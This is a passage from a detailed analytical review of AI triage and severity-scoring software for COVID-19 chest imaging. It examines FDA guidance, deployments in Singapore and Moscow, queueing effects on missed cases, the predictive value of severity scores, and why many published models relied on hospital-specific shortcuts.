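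The FDA's guidance, *Enforcement Policy for Imaging Systems During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2020), also advised companies on labels. A label should state that the software was only an aid and that a properly trained professional must interpret every image. It should describe the data behind the software and any limits those data placed on its use, for example if all the images came from a few hospitals abroad. Unless the FDA had already authorised the software for such uses, the label should warn doctors not to rely on the software's results for screening, diagnosis or decisions about a patient's care.

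That last warning is hard to reconcile with the reason for installing the software. A hospital short of radiologists wanted help with decisions about patients, and the San Diego survey reported such help as a benefit of the tool. The FDA's caution was still reasonable, because waiving the usual review meant it could not check a company's evidence in advance. It limited the waiver to uses in which a doctor was supposed to catch the errors. Companies seeking broader uses could apply for an emergency use authorisation or take another route.

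According to AuntMinnie's *CuraCloud's AI brain software expands to chest CT*, the FDA allowed CuraCloud to extend its software for detecting bleeding on head CT to chest CT. The new version could flag "incidental" pneumonia associated with COVID-19 and send an alert to the radiologist's reading list. So software could move a scan up the list if it happened to show suspicious pneumonia, but a company could not offer the software as the main way to sort suspected COVID-19 patients.

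The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) kept the policy in force for 180 days after the end of the public health emergency. The agency expected the emergency to end on 11 May 2023, so the policy would end in early November, years after the first wave.

### Flags in Singapore's screening centre

The tool at Singapore's National Centre for Infectious Diseases would have fit the FDA's preferences fairly well, although the agency had no authority over it. It was designed to detect pneumonia of any cause, and a radiologist made every diagnosis. Of the 971 pneumonia images that Sim and colleagues used in the final stage of training, 506 came from COVID-19 patients and 465 from patients with bacterial or other viral pneumonia.

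The X-ray machines sent each frontal image to both the hospital's archive and a separate workstation. Software on the workstation labeled the image 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia in less than three seconds. The result went into the radiology department's system, which moved images labeled 1 to the top of the reading list, oldest first.

Before using the software in routine work, the team tried it for a week on 1,440 X-rays, and its accuracy held up when they put it into service. Sim and colleagues give these counts for the 3,714 live images, with the judgement of senior radiologists as the standard:

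| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 149 | 40 | 189 |
| No pneumonia | 103 | 3,422 | 3,525 |
| Total | 252 | 3,462 | 3,714 |

A flagged image was about 50 times as likely to show pneumonia as an unflagged one (59% against 1.2%). This is a good result for deciding which images to read first.

The flag was almost useless for identifying who had the virus. It picked out only 48 of the 607 infected patients. If each X-ray belonged to a different patient, 19% of flagged patients were infected, compared with 16% of everyone in the group. Even if all 48 had pneumonia, 101 of the 149 pneumonias that the software found were in people without a positive test.

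Most of the centre's patients had few or no symptoms, because COVID-19 was spreading through the dormitories of Singapore's foreign workers and the authorities were tracing and testing contacts aggressively. The software had been trained to score a clear X-ray as 0 even if the person was infected, so it was working as intended when it did not flag infected people with clear lungs. Sim and colleagues wanted to find the patients most likely to deteriorate, and relied on the PCR test to detect infection. The flags would have been dangerous only if staff had assumed that unflagged patients were uninfected.

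### From nine minutes to seven

Sim and colleagues measured turnaround time from when the radiographer finished the X-ray to when the radiologist approved the report. The average was nine minutes in the three weeks before the software went live and seven minutes in the three weeks after, a fall of 22%. The centre's doctors and radiologists had agreed on a target of one hour, and the average was already well within it before the software arrived, so it is hard to see what a patient would have gained from saving two minutes.

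It is also doubtful that the new reading order produced them. The software flagged about 7% of the live images. If the share was similar in those three weeks, and if the two averages cover all X-rays, as they appear to, even instant reports on every flagged image would have cut the overall average by only about 0.6 minutes. Reordering would have cut it by less, because the other images would have waited while the radiologist read the flagged ones.

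Something else must explain most of the fall. There may have been fewer patients or more radiologists on duty in the later three weeks, and either is quite possible in an outbreak that was changing from week to week. Radiologists could also see the software's result, and they may have approved unflagged X-rays more quickly. The radiologist at Wuhan's Renmin Hospital read faster with software on screen, too. Faster reading would be a real benefit if the reports were just as good, but Sim and colleagues did not study the effect on the radiologists' accuracy, which automation bias could have lowered.

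Sim and colleagues called the improvement modest and wrote that their centre had too few pneumonia cases to fully demonstrate the software's value. They expected a larger improvement at hospitals where demand for reports surged.

### Why a new order adds no capacity

Suppose six X-rays, A to F, are waiting for one radiologist, who needs five minutes for each. B and F show pneumonia. The software correctly flags F, wrongly flags D, and misses B.

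| X-ray | Shows | Flagged? | Report ready, in order of arrival | Report ready, flagged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No pneumonia | No | 5 min | 15 min |
| B | Pneumonia | No | 10 min | 20 min |
| C | No pneumonia | No | 15 min | 25 min |
| D | No pneumonia | Yes | 20 min | 5 min |
| E | No pneumonia | No | 25 min | 30 min |
| F | Pneumonia | Yes | 30 min | 10 min |

Either way, the radiologist finishes after 30 minutes and the six patients wait an average of 17.5 minutes. Patient F gets a report 20 minutes sooner, but A, B, C and E wait longer. B, who is ill, waits twice as long. The average for the two patients with pneumonia still falls from 20 minutes to 15, so a study that reported only this average would count this as a success. If more flagged X-rays arrive before the radiologist reaches B, each adds another five minutes to B's wait.

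Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, worked out the general case. Most of them were researchers at the FDA. They assumed that reading an image takes as long with the software as without it, so that only the order changes. The average wait of patients with the disease is then

W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

where Se is the software's sensitivity, W₊ is the average wait for a flagged image and W₋ the average wait for an unflagged one. The second term is the cost to missed patients. It is small when the software misses few of them, but this is no comfort to the patients concerned, who wait the full W₋.

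How much time the software saves depends mostly on how busy the radiologist is. Thompson and colleagues assumed a tool with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity, a disease that one patient in ten has, and a single radiologist who needs 10 minutes per image. They estimated that patients with the disease would be seen about 2 minutes sooner if the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour sooner if the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The second figure looks too high, because the textbook formula for such a queue gives an average wait of only 40 minutes at that workload without the software. With the software, a flagged image would wait about 2 minutes and an unflagged one about 49, so patients with the disease would save roughly 36 minutes on average. Even with this correction, reordering saves substantial time only when the queue is long. The queue in Singapore was short,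 since the whole process took nine minutes.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, found the same pattern at a Chicago hospital with software that looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans. After the hospital introduced the software, the average time to a first report on scans that showed a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47 during working hours. At nights and weekends it fell from 45 minutes to 42, which could be chance. The radiologists' list was more crowded during working hours, when examinations of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes, compared with every 3.2 minutes at other times. Using the hospital's own workload, the researchers' queueing model predicted reductions of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes outside them, not far from the observed 22 and 3.

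The Chicago result is encouraging for a hospital in a surge, since queues work the same way for clots and pneumonia, but it is not proof because the study was another before-and-after comparison. Judging by the study's dates, the software arrived around the end of 2019, so nearly all of the "after" period fell in the pandemic, when much else in the hospital changed. The team also discarded almost a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible. Only later studies, such as the English randomised trial, set the order of the queue at random.

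### What happens to the missed cases

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the longest waits as well as the averages. They built a computer simulation of a university hospital's X-ray department from its real arrival and reporting times and ran about a million X-rays through it. In the real department, a report took 80 minutes on average and up to 17 hours. The simulated software looked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top. Infiltrate, the finding closest to COVID-19 pneumonia, ranked lower. These are the average and longest times to a report, in minutes:

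| X-ray shows | In order of arrival | AI order | AI order with a waiting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 / 890 | 36 / 1,178 | 39 / 979 |
| Infiltrate | 80 / 916 | 59 / 2,144 | 58 / 1,279 |
| No finding | 80 / 940 | 114 / 2,093 | 114 / 1,412 |

Patients with an infiltrate got their reports 21 minutes sooner on average, but the longest wait among them rose from about 15 hours to almost 36. The software missed a quarter of infiltrates, a slightly higher share than the Singapore tool missed of pneumonias. When it classified an X-ray with an infiltrate as normal, that X-ray went to the bottom of the list.

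Lowering the threshold did not fix the long waits. When Baltruschat and colleagues set the software to miss only 5% of infiltrates, it also flagged 27% of the X-rays that had none. The longest wait hardly changed, at 2,120 minutes, and the average rose from 59 to 68 minutes. When more X-rays are flagged as urgent, each has more urgent X-rays ahead of it, and if the software flagged everything, the X-rays would be read in order of arrival.

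A limit on waiting time worked better. Once an X-ray had waited beyond a set time, the system moved it to the front of the queue, regardless of the software's result. This removed much of the extra delay for cases the software had missed and added only about three minutes to the average wait for patients with a pneumothorax. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that the limit solves the problem. That is too strong for infiltrates, where the longest wait was still six hours longer than without the software.

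The 40 missed patients in Singapore can't have been delayed much, because the queue was so short. At a hospital with a backlog of several hours, where reordering helps flagged patients most, missed patients could have waited much longer. That hospital would need a safeguard like the waiting limit to get the larger benefit without the larger risk.

AI triage can also delay care for patients with other urgent conditions. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) warns that a study may miss these delays if it follows only the diseases the software is designed to detect. Sim and colleagues trained their tool to give a 0 to any X-ray without pneumonia, even one that showed a collapsed lung. This was reasonable at a centre that saw only suspected COVID-19 patients. In an ordinary emergency department, the same rule would put a patient with a collapsed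 lung behind every patient flagged for pneumonia, including false alarms, unless a doctor noticed and phoned the radiologist.

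## Severity scores used to decide who needs a hospital bed

Singapore's software changed how soon a radiologist read an X-ray. Severity software was meant to inform the bigger decision of who needed a hospital bed. Most studies of it tested whether patients with more lung damage fared worse, and on the whole they did. These studies were not designed to show whether patients fared better because a computer had measured the damage.

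### From a scan to a grade

*CT-based COVID-19 Triage* (Goncharov, Pisov and colleagues, 2020) describes how such software processes a CT scan. One neural network marks every point inside the lungs, and a further step separates the left lung from the right. Another network marks the points showing ground-glass opacity or consolidation. Each point represents a small, known volume, so the program can add up the volume of damaged tissue and divide it by the volume of the lung.

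Turning the percentage into a grade is a matter of convention. On the Russian scale, CT-0 means no sign of pneumonia, and each further grade covers another 25% of the lung, up to CT-4 for damage above 75%. The worse lung sets the grade. CAD4COVID-CT, a program from the Dutch company Thirona, instead scores each of the five lobes from 0 to 5 and adds the scores, for a maximum of 25. Here are both methods applied to an invented patient:

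| Lobe | Volume (mL) | Damaged (mL) | Share damaged | Lobe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right upper | 900 | 270 | 30% | 3 |
| Right middle | 400 | 150 | 38% | 3 |
| Right lower | 1,200 | 880 | 73% | 4 |
| Left upper | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 1 |
| Left lower | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 3 |
| Both lungs | 4,500 | 1,700 | 38% | 14 |

The right lung is worse, with 1,300 of its 2,500 mL damaged, or 52%. That makes the patient a CT-3, which in Moscow meant a hospital bed. If the scale used the damaged share of both lungs combined, which is 38%, the patient would be a CT-2 and would go home. The patient would also go home if the software missed 75 mL of the damage in the right lung, because that lung's share would fall to 49%.

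Errors of that size are quite possible. Goncharov and colleagues had only 79 scans with outlined damage to train on. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap), most of their networks scored a little over 0.6 against the radiologists' outlines, while two radiologists scored 0.87 against each other. Yet the software's severity ranking of 32 COVID-19 scans almost exactly matched the ranking based on the radiologists' outlines. It was good at telling severe cases from mild ones, which is easier than deciding whether a patient is above or below 50%.

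The percentage also doesn't show what caused the damage. When Goncharov and colleagues used it to tell COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia, the AUC was only about 0.6, and they had to add a separate output for that task.

### Moscow's outpatient CT centres

Moscow relied on CT grades to decide which COVID-19 patients went to hospital. Morozov, Kuzmina and colleagues (2020), who worked for the city's health department, describe the system in *Mobilizing the Academic and Practical Potential of Diagnostic Radiology*. The city turned clinics into round-the-clock CT centres with 48 scanners in total, and radiologists read the scans remotely. Patients graded CT-0 to CT-2 went home and were followed up by telemedicine, while sicker patients went to hospital. By 19 October 2020 the centres had carried out 268,567 scans. About a third of the city's COVID-19 diagnoses were based on imaging, a practice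 also used in Hubei in February 2020.

Radiologists estimated the grade by eye, because outlining the damage by hand can take hours. Morozov, Reshetnikov and colleagues (2020) checked these grades against a second scan about nine days later in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computed Tomography for Identifying Hospitalization*. Of 908 patients whose first grade meant home care, 48 (5.3%) had worsened to CT-3 or CT-4. That is fairly reassuring, but the sample of 973 was under 1% of the people who had come to the centres, and it included only those who had a second scan, so it would have missed anyone who died at home before having one.

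The city began connecting AI services to its scanners in late April, and by October they had processed more than 350,000 scans. Morozov, Kuzmina and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 92% for signs of COVID-19. Their error rates imply that about 80% of the scans used to calculate those figures were positive, but only about half of the scans at the outpatient centres showed pneumonia. The figures therefore probably don't reflect how the services performed on an ordinary day there.

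The radiologist saw an extra set of images with the damage outlined, the percentage of each lung affected and a suggested grade, and then chose the final grade. Officially, the output was for research only. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Affect the Assessment of Lung Lesions* (Morozov, Chernina and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists' grades on 115,618 scans processed by at least one of five AI services with grades on 144,976 scans processed by none. Radiologists with AI gave 4.7% to 27.6% fewer CT-3 or CT-4 grades, depending on the service. They also gave fewer CT-0 grades.

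The team suspects that radiologists overestimate heavy damage by eye and that the outlines made their estimates more accurate. Damage above 50% was a reason to admit a patient, so fewer high grades could have meant fewer admissions. But the services joined the project at different times, and a quarter of the AI-processed scans came from November, compared with 9% of the others. By then the patients were older than average for the period, and the radiologists had months of practice with a scale they had not used before 2020.

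In November alone, the difference in high grades was no longer significant. Only CT-0 still differed, making up 17.0% of scans with AI and 18.6% without. The team suggests that radiologists had become better at judging damage, perhaps partly by checking the software's outlines. It's equally possible that the AI never had much effect on the high grades.

Even a real drop in high grades could be harmful. It would free beds if the radiologists had been overestimating severity, but it would send sick people home if the software was underestimating it. Morozov, Chernina and colleagues did not track what happened to the patients and call for research on how the change affects recovery and deaths.

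RADLogics, an American company that supplied one of the services, claims that its software also made reporting faster. According to AuntMinnie's *Use of AI to analyze chest CT shortens turnaround times in Russia*, reports took seven minutes less, a fall of about 30%. This is not an independent finding, because the company announced it jointly with the Moscow Center for Diagnostics & Telemedicine, which ran the project. Saving seven minutes also matters little for outpatients who would be sent home anyway.

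### Liège: a score for patients already in hospital

In *Automatized lung disease quantification in patients with COVID-19 as a predictive tool*, Guiot, Maes and colleagues (2022) ran CAD4COVID-CT on scans from 476 patients admitted to the University Hospital of Liège with COVID-19 between March 2020 and April 2021. One of the authors worked for Thirona. The study tested whether the score on arrival predicted intensive care, a ventilator or death. It could not test the choice between home and hospital, because all the patients had already been admitted.

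The score predicted admission to intensive care well. About half the patients were admitted there, and the odds rose by about 30% with each extra point on the 25-point scale, after adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and wave of the pandemic. Among patients from the second wave, the AUC was 0.84 for intensive care and 0.71 for ventilation. The best cut-off for intensive care was 14, which is the invented patient's score. In the first wave, 87% of the patients who went to intensive care met that cut-off, but so did 42% of those who did not.

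The link between lung damage and death was barely detectable. Older patients arrived with less lung damage than younger ones but died more often, which Guiot and colleagues attributed to their other illnesses. A hospital that assigned beds strictly by lung damage would therefore have given low priority to some of the patients most likely to die.

Guiot and colleagues conclude that the software can guide triage and that it relieved the radiologists' workload. However, they did not measure workload or describe any decision a doctor made using the score. The study was a retrospective test of prediction at a hospital that had the software.

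### X-ray scores for hospitals short of radiologists

Many hospitals have an X-ray machine but no CT scanner, and some have no radiologist. Companies that sold X-ray software for tuberculosis screening in such places added COVID-19 functions in 2020. Two of the best-known products were qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, and an X-ray version of CAD4COVID.

Mushtaq, Pennella and colleagues (2020), in *Initial chest radiographs and artificial intelligence (AI) predict clinical outcomes in COVID-19*, tested qXR on 697 infected patients at a Milan emergency department in the first wave. The software calculated the share of each lung that looked hazy or dense and averaged the two. Its AUC was 0.66 for death and 0.77 for a combined outcome of intensive care or death. Two experienced radiologists who scored the same X-rays by hand did about as well (0.67 and 0.75).

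At the cut-off the team chose, the software flagged 77% of the patients who died and 41% of the rest. About three in ten flagged patients died, compared with 19% of all patients. That difference is useful for planning a ward but is a weak basis for refusing someone a bed. The software also misclassified dense breast tissue as lung disease in one patient and fluid around the lung as extensive consolidation in another.

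Mushtaq and colleagues ran qXR on the X-rays afterwards, so it can't have influenced anyone's care. They suggest that the software could be a "game-changer" where resources are short, but they tested it in a 1,350-bed teaching hospital where the two radiologists had 24 and 30 years of experience. In *Artificial intelligence matches subjective severity assessment of pneumonia*, a study of 405 patients in the United States and South Korea, Ebrahimian, Homayounieh and colleagues (2021) also found that an AI score matched radiologists' scores. Some of these researchers were Qure.ai employees. Neither study shows how the software performs in a district hospital with an old X-ray machine and nobody to catch its mistakes.

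An independent test in two poorer countries had discouraging results, although it assessed detection of infection rather than severity. Linsen, Kamoun and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19*, ran two commercial tools on X-rays from 671 patients in Malawi and Zambia. Both tools came from companies that also sell tuberculosis software, and the team had to agree not to reveal which product got which result. The tools' AUCs were 0.57, barely better than guessing, and 0.70. Radiologists did no better than the second tool and wrongly suspected COVID-19 in about half of the uninfected patients.

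*The Predictive Role of Artificial Intelligence-Based Chest CT Quantification* (Szabó, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier test in which CAD4COVID's X-ray version did much better, with an AUC of 0.81 against PCR, and outperformed six radiologists. That test also measured detection of infection, so it can't show whether the software could identify who needed a bed.

### What the score adds to an oxygen reading

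A nurse can estimate a patient's blood oxygen in under a minute with a clip on the finger. Damaged lungs take up less oxygen, so a severity score partly repeats the clip's reading. In Milan, patients with higher qXR scores tended to have poorer oxygenation. Neither the Milan nor the Liège team adjusted for oxygen, so their results can't show how much a doctor who already had an oxygen reading would have learned from the software.

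In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence CT quantification in predicting COVID-19 subjects' prognosis*, Arian, Mehrabi Nejad and colleagues (2023) compared an AI's measure of lung damage with oxygen level in 90 patients in Tehran. Half of the patients had needed intensive care or a ventilator, or had died. The AI's damage percentage alone had an AUC of 0.64, against 0.81 for oxygen level. A simple rule, oxygen below 88%, classified 80.5% of patients correctly. Adding weakened immunity and other illnesses raised this to 82.8%, and adding the AI's percentage raised it to 83.9%.

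The last two percentages correspond to 72 and 73 correct out of 87 patients with complete data, so adding the software led to one more patient being classified correctly. With so few patients, the true benefit could well be larger, but Arian and colleagues also chose their cut-offs on the same patients, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

Szabó and colleagues got a better result for the software in Budapest. They used CAD4COVID-CT, which Thirona offered free during the pandemic, on 326 hospital patients, 85 of whom deteriorated. Each extra point on the severity score was associated with 15% higher odds of deterioration on its own, and 8% higher odds after adjusting for oxygen level, medical history and C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. At 8% per point, a ten-point increase roughly doubles the odds. Oxygen level was no longer a significant predictor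 once the score was in the model, as one would expect if the two overlap. The team did not test the model at another hospital and calls its results hypothesis-generating.

Di Napoli, Tagliente and colleagues (2022) did use another hospital. For *3D CT-Inclusive Deep-Learning Model to Predict Mortality, ICU Admittance, and Intubation*, they trained a network on scans from two Italian hospitals and tested it both on other patients from those two and on patients from a third. The network learned directly from the images instead of calculating a percentage. Clinical data here means age, sex, symptoms and other illnesses. Each cell gives the AUC at the original hospitals, then at the third:

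| Information used | Death | Ventilator | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT only | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| CT and clinical data | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.70 |
| CT, clinical data and blood tests | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.69 |
| Clinical data and blood tests, no CT | 0.71 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.57 |

At the original hospitals, adding clinical data to the scan seemed to make the forecasts almost perfect. Most of that gain disappeared at the third hospital, where the combined model was still better than the scan alone, but by only 0.02 for predicting death.

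The models without CT did little better than chance at the third hospital (bottom row), so for this network a scan was more useful than a list of symptoms, illnesses and blood values. But Di Napoli and colleagues do not list oxygen level among their inputs. An emergency doctor also has that reading, and in Tehran it contributed most to the prediction, so the result is a weaker argument for CT than it appears.

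### When the score helps to cause the outcome

Admission to intensive care is an awkward outcome to predict because it depends partly on doctors' decisions. Liège expanded its intensive care unit during the pandemic and, in the second wave, changed its admission procedure to keep beds for the most severe cases. The same patient might have gone to intensive care in one month and stayed on a ward in another.

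The doctors who decided which patients went to intensive care could have seen the CT scan or the radiologist's report. If they moved a patient there because the lung damage was extensive, a score that measures the damage would predict the move, whether or not the patient needed it. This would help explain why the scores in Liège and Milan predicted intensive care better than death. Age probably explains part of the gap too, as 99 of the 133 deaths in Milan happened outside intensive care.

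In some places, official policy used chest scans to help decide where patients went. St Petersburg's triage centres based admission on symptoms, oxygen levels and the lung damage seen on CT, according to *Vaccine effectiveness against referral to hospital after SARS-CoV-2 infection in St. Petersburg*. A hospital described in *Adapting for the COVID-19 pandemic in Ecuador* used a score from Huawei's software, confirmed by a radiologist, to assign patients to different parts of the building. Testing whether such a score predicted admission or placement would mostly show whether staff had followed the policy.

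Acting on a score can also make the score look less accurate than it is. In the Moscow study of repeat scans, 65 patients had a first scan graded severe enough for hospital, and 47 of them had improved to CT-2 or better by the second scan. Morozov, Reshetnikov and colleagues counted these 47 as false alarms, which gave a sensitivity of only 28%. They acknowledge that treatment may explain the improvement. If it does, the system was right to grade some of these patients as needing hospital care.

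A severity score can look less accurate in hindsight when the hospital care it prompts works better. Suppose that 100 patients with high scores are admitted and that 40 of them would have deteriorated at home. If hospital care prevents half of those cases, a researcher who reviews the records finds that only 20 deteriorated and concludes that the score was a mediocre predictor. If hospital care prevents none, all 40 deteriorate and the same score looks twice as good.

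A severity score can improve care only if it changes a decision, so it matters most for patients whose score conflicts with everything else the doctor knows. For example, a patient might have damage in 55% of a lung but have normal oxygen levels and want to go home. Admitting that patient could save their life if ward staff notice a sudden decline sooner than a telemedicine doctor would, but it could also take the last bed from a breathless 80-year-old with a low score. Szabó and colleagues write that using the score in daily triage "could greatly improve clinical outcome". However, their study, like those in Liège, Milan and Tehran, compared scores with what happened to patients under existing care and did not test what would have happened if doctors had given the beds to different people.

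## Why most published COVID-19 imaging models failed outside their own data

While hospitals in Wuhan, San Diego, Singapore and Moscow were installing AI software, researchers published hundreds of papers on models that detected COVID-19 on chest images or predicted how patients would fare. Many papers reported AUCs above 0.9. Researchers usually tested a model on images from the same sources as its training images, and models that scored very well on that test often did much worse on patients from other hospitals.

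### From 2,212 papers to none

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers and preprints that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020. They narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| Duplicates removed | 2,150 |
| Title or abstract relevant | 415 |
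| Full text relevant | 319 |
| Methods documented well enough to reproduce | 61 |

In the last stage, Roberts and colleagues excluded four in five of the remaining papers, including several from leading journals. They based this on the write-up, not the quality of the software. Among the rejected papers on deep learning (the kind of neural network used in most of these tools), 61% did not properly explain how the researchers chose their final model, and 58% did not explain how they prepared the images. The University of Cambridge, which led the review, announced that none of more than 300 models was suitable for detecting COVID-19. That goes further than the evidence, because the review examined only the final 61 papers in detail (62 in the journal version), and it is impossible to tell from the others whether their models worked.

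Roberts and colleagues found a high risk of bias in 54 of the 61 papers, meaning that flaws in the choice of patients, the labels or the analysis could have made the model look better than it was. The risk was unclear in the other seven. Forty-seven papers had no external validation, which is a test on patients from a source that supplied none of the training data. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of these tests unintentionally used the model's own training images. The reviewers judged none of the models fit for clinical use because no paper combined a reproducible method, good practice and enough external validation.

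A second review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), covered prediction models of every kind, including those based on symptoms and blood tests. It was a "living" review, updated as new studies appeared. By April 2020 it had assessed 66 models, 34 of which diagnosed COVID-19 from images, and rated all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias. Those at high risk included the Beijing–Wuhan CT system and the model from Wuhan's Renmin Hospital.

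By their third update, which covered studies up to 1 July 2020, Wynants and colleagues had rated 226 of 232 models at high risk of bias and the other six as unclear. Of the 75 models that diagnosed COVID-19 from images, 73% came from studies with an inappropriate or unclear design. For about half, the reviewers could not tell whether the comparison patients were suspected of having COVID-19, like the patients a triage tool has to sort. In the final version, from 2022, they rated 29 of 606 models at low risk of bias. But they had stopped assessing diagnostic models because PCR tests were widely available, so those 29 all predict a patient's future course or a healthy person's risk.

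A high risk of bias makes a model's published accuracy figures poor evidence of whether it works, but it does not prove that the model fails. The Beijing–Wuhan system may have worked well in the hospitals that used it. Neither review tested the models on new patients.

### How a network learns the hospital

In early 2020, most developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They often took images of infected patients from one public collection and comparison images from another. In 16 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues examined, the comparison images came from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could score well on such data by telling children from adults.

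Even when all the patients are adults, the two collections differ in ways that have nothing to do with disease. Hospitals use different machines, position patients differently and put different letters on the film to mark the left or right side. In training, a network can use any part of the image that reduces its errors. If every infected patient's X-ray comes from hospital A and all the others come from hospital B, the style of the letters predicts the label perfectly. The letters are also easy to learn because they look the same on every film from a given hospital, while the opacities of COVID-19 vary and can be faint.

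Testing the network on held-back images from the same two hospitals does not expose the problem, because the letters predict the label there too.

In an extreme, invented example, Hospital A treats nearly all the COVID-19 patients and puts a square marker on its X-rays, while Hospital B treats nearly everyone else and uses a round marker. A model flags every X-ray with a square marker, whatever the lungs look like. Two more hospitals then try the model. Hospital C has two machines, one for each marker, and uses whichever is free. Hospital D keeps its square-marker machine mainly for the isolation ward, where doctors put patients they suspect of having COVID-19.

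| | A and B (held-back images) | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Correctly flagged | 98 | 20 | 32 |
| Other patients | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2 | 80 | 32 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98% | 50% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At hospital C, the model does no better than chance, and testing it there would show this. Hospital D is more dangerous because the model gets a respectable AUC in an external test, even though its flags only repeat what the doctors had already guessed when they chose the ward.

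### What the networks looked at

In autumn 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated the problem with real images in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained one network the way many published models had been built, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 comparison X-rays from a single American hospital. They trained a second network on data that looked better. Both groups of X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and the others from just one.

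Each network had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from its own sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other's images, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70, about halfway to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients with clear lungs do not explain it.

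The team then used three methods to find out what the networks were responding to. The first was a saliency map, which colours each point of an X-ray by how much it affects the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm and outline of the heart, which radiologists do not normally check for COVID-19.

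For the second method, they trained other networks to redraw an X-ray from one group so that it looked as if it belonged to the other. The redrawn "COVID-19" images had cloudier lungs, so a network could have learned real signs of disease from these data. But the markers and image borders often changed too.

Saliency maps and redrawn images only suggest what matters to a network, so the third method was to edit X-rays by hand and see how the network's score changed. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The estimated probability of infection rose from about one in a million to about one in two for the uninfected patient. It stayed at around 99% for the infected patient, so the network's estimate did not depend on the marker alone. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. In another uninfected patient's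 X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. This raised the estimated odds of infection several hundredfold, although the estimated probability stayed below 1%.

Some shortcuts, like the marker at hospital D, work at more than one hospital. Radiographers usually X-ray patients from behind while they stand, but from the front if they are too ill to stand. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could learn to recognise the direction of the beam or the patient's sex, and still do so with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher on images from the other source. A COVID-19 model that relies on the front view will seem to work wherever infected patients are sicker than the rest. The team therefore concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is a rough estimate, since they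 did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from shortcuts that also work at other hospitals.

Shortcuts also affect models for other diseases. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it appears on many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a network on such X-rays and found an AUC of 0.85 when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.77 when they did not. On images from another hospital, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. This is a problem for triage, which needs to find the patients without drains because those with drains are already being treated.

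### Ten models retrained on British X-rays

The National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID) gave developers some of the better data they needed. It holds 45,635 chest X-rays from 19,700 patients at 26 British hospital centres, with PCR results and dates. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on 20,515 of these images. They kept all images from the Leeds area out of training, then tested the models on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds hospitals and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain. Because they retrained the models, their results show what the designs could do with better data, and the original versions might have done worse.

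Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90, but the ten models scored between 0.65 and 0.78 in Leeds and between 0.59 and 0.71 in Granada.

Harkness and colleagues describe the performance on British patients as comparable to that of radiologists. The comparison is loose, because the radiologists' figures come from other studies with other patients, and the paper gives their AUC as 0.71 in one place and 0.78 in another. The best model classified 75% of the Leeds X-rays correctly, against 76% to 84% for radiologists in one of those studies. But only 16% of the Leeds X-rays were positive, so a program that called every X-ray negative would have been right 84% of the time. Only about a third of the X-rays that the best model flagged were actually positive.

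The same model's sensitivity fell from 65% in Leeds to 30% in Granada. Part of the drop may come from the labels. Harkness and colleagues counted a British X-ray as positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before it and 28 days after it, while the Spanish collection required a positive test within 24 hours of the X-ray. The direction of the beam may matter too. In the training data, 83% of the positive X-rays were front views, compared with 65% of the negative ones, and in Leeds the best model produced more false positives on front views. The Granada collection has no front views, so a model that partly relied on them would give infected patients there lower scores. The study can't separate these causes from real differences between British and Spanish patients.

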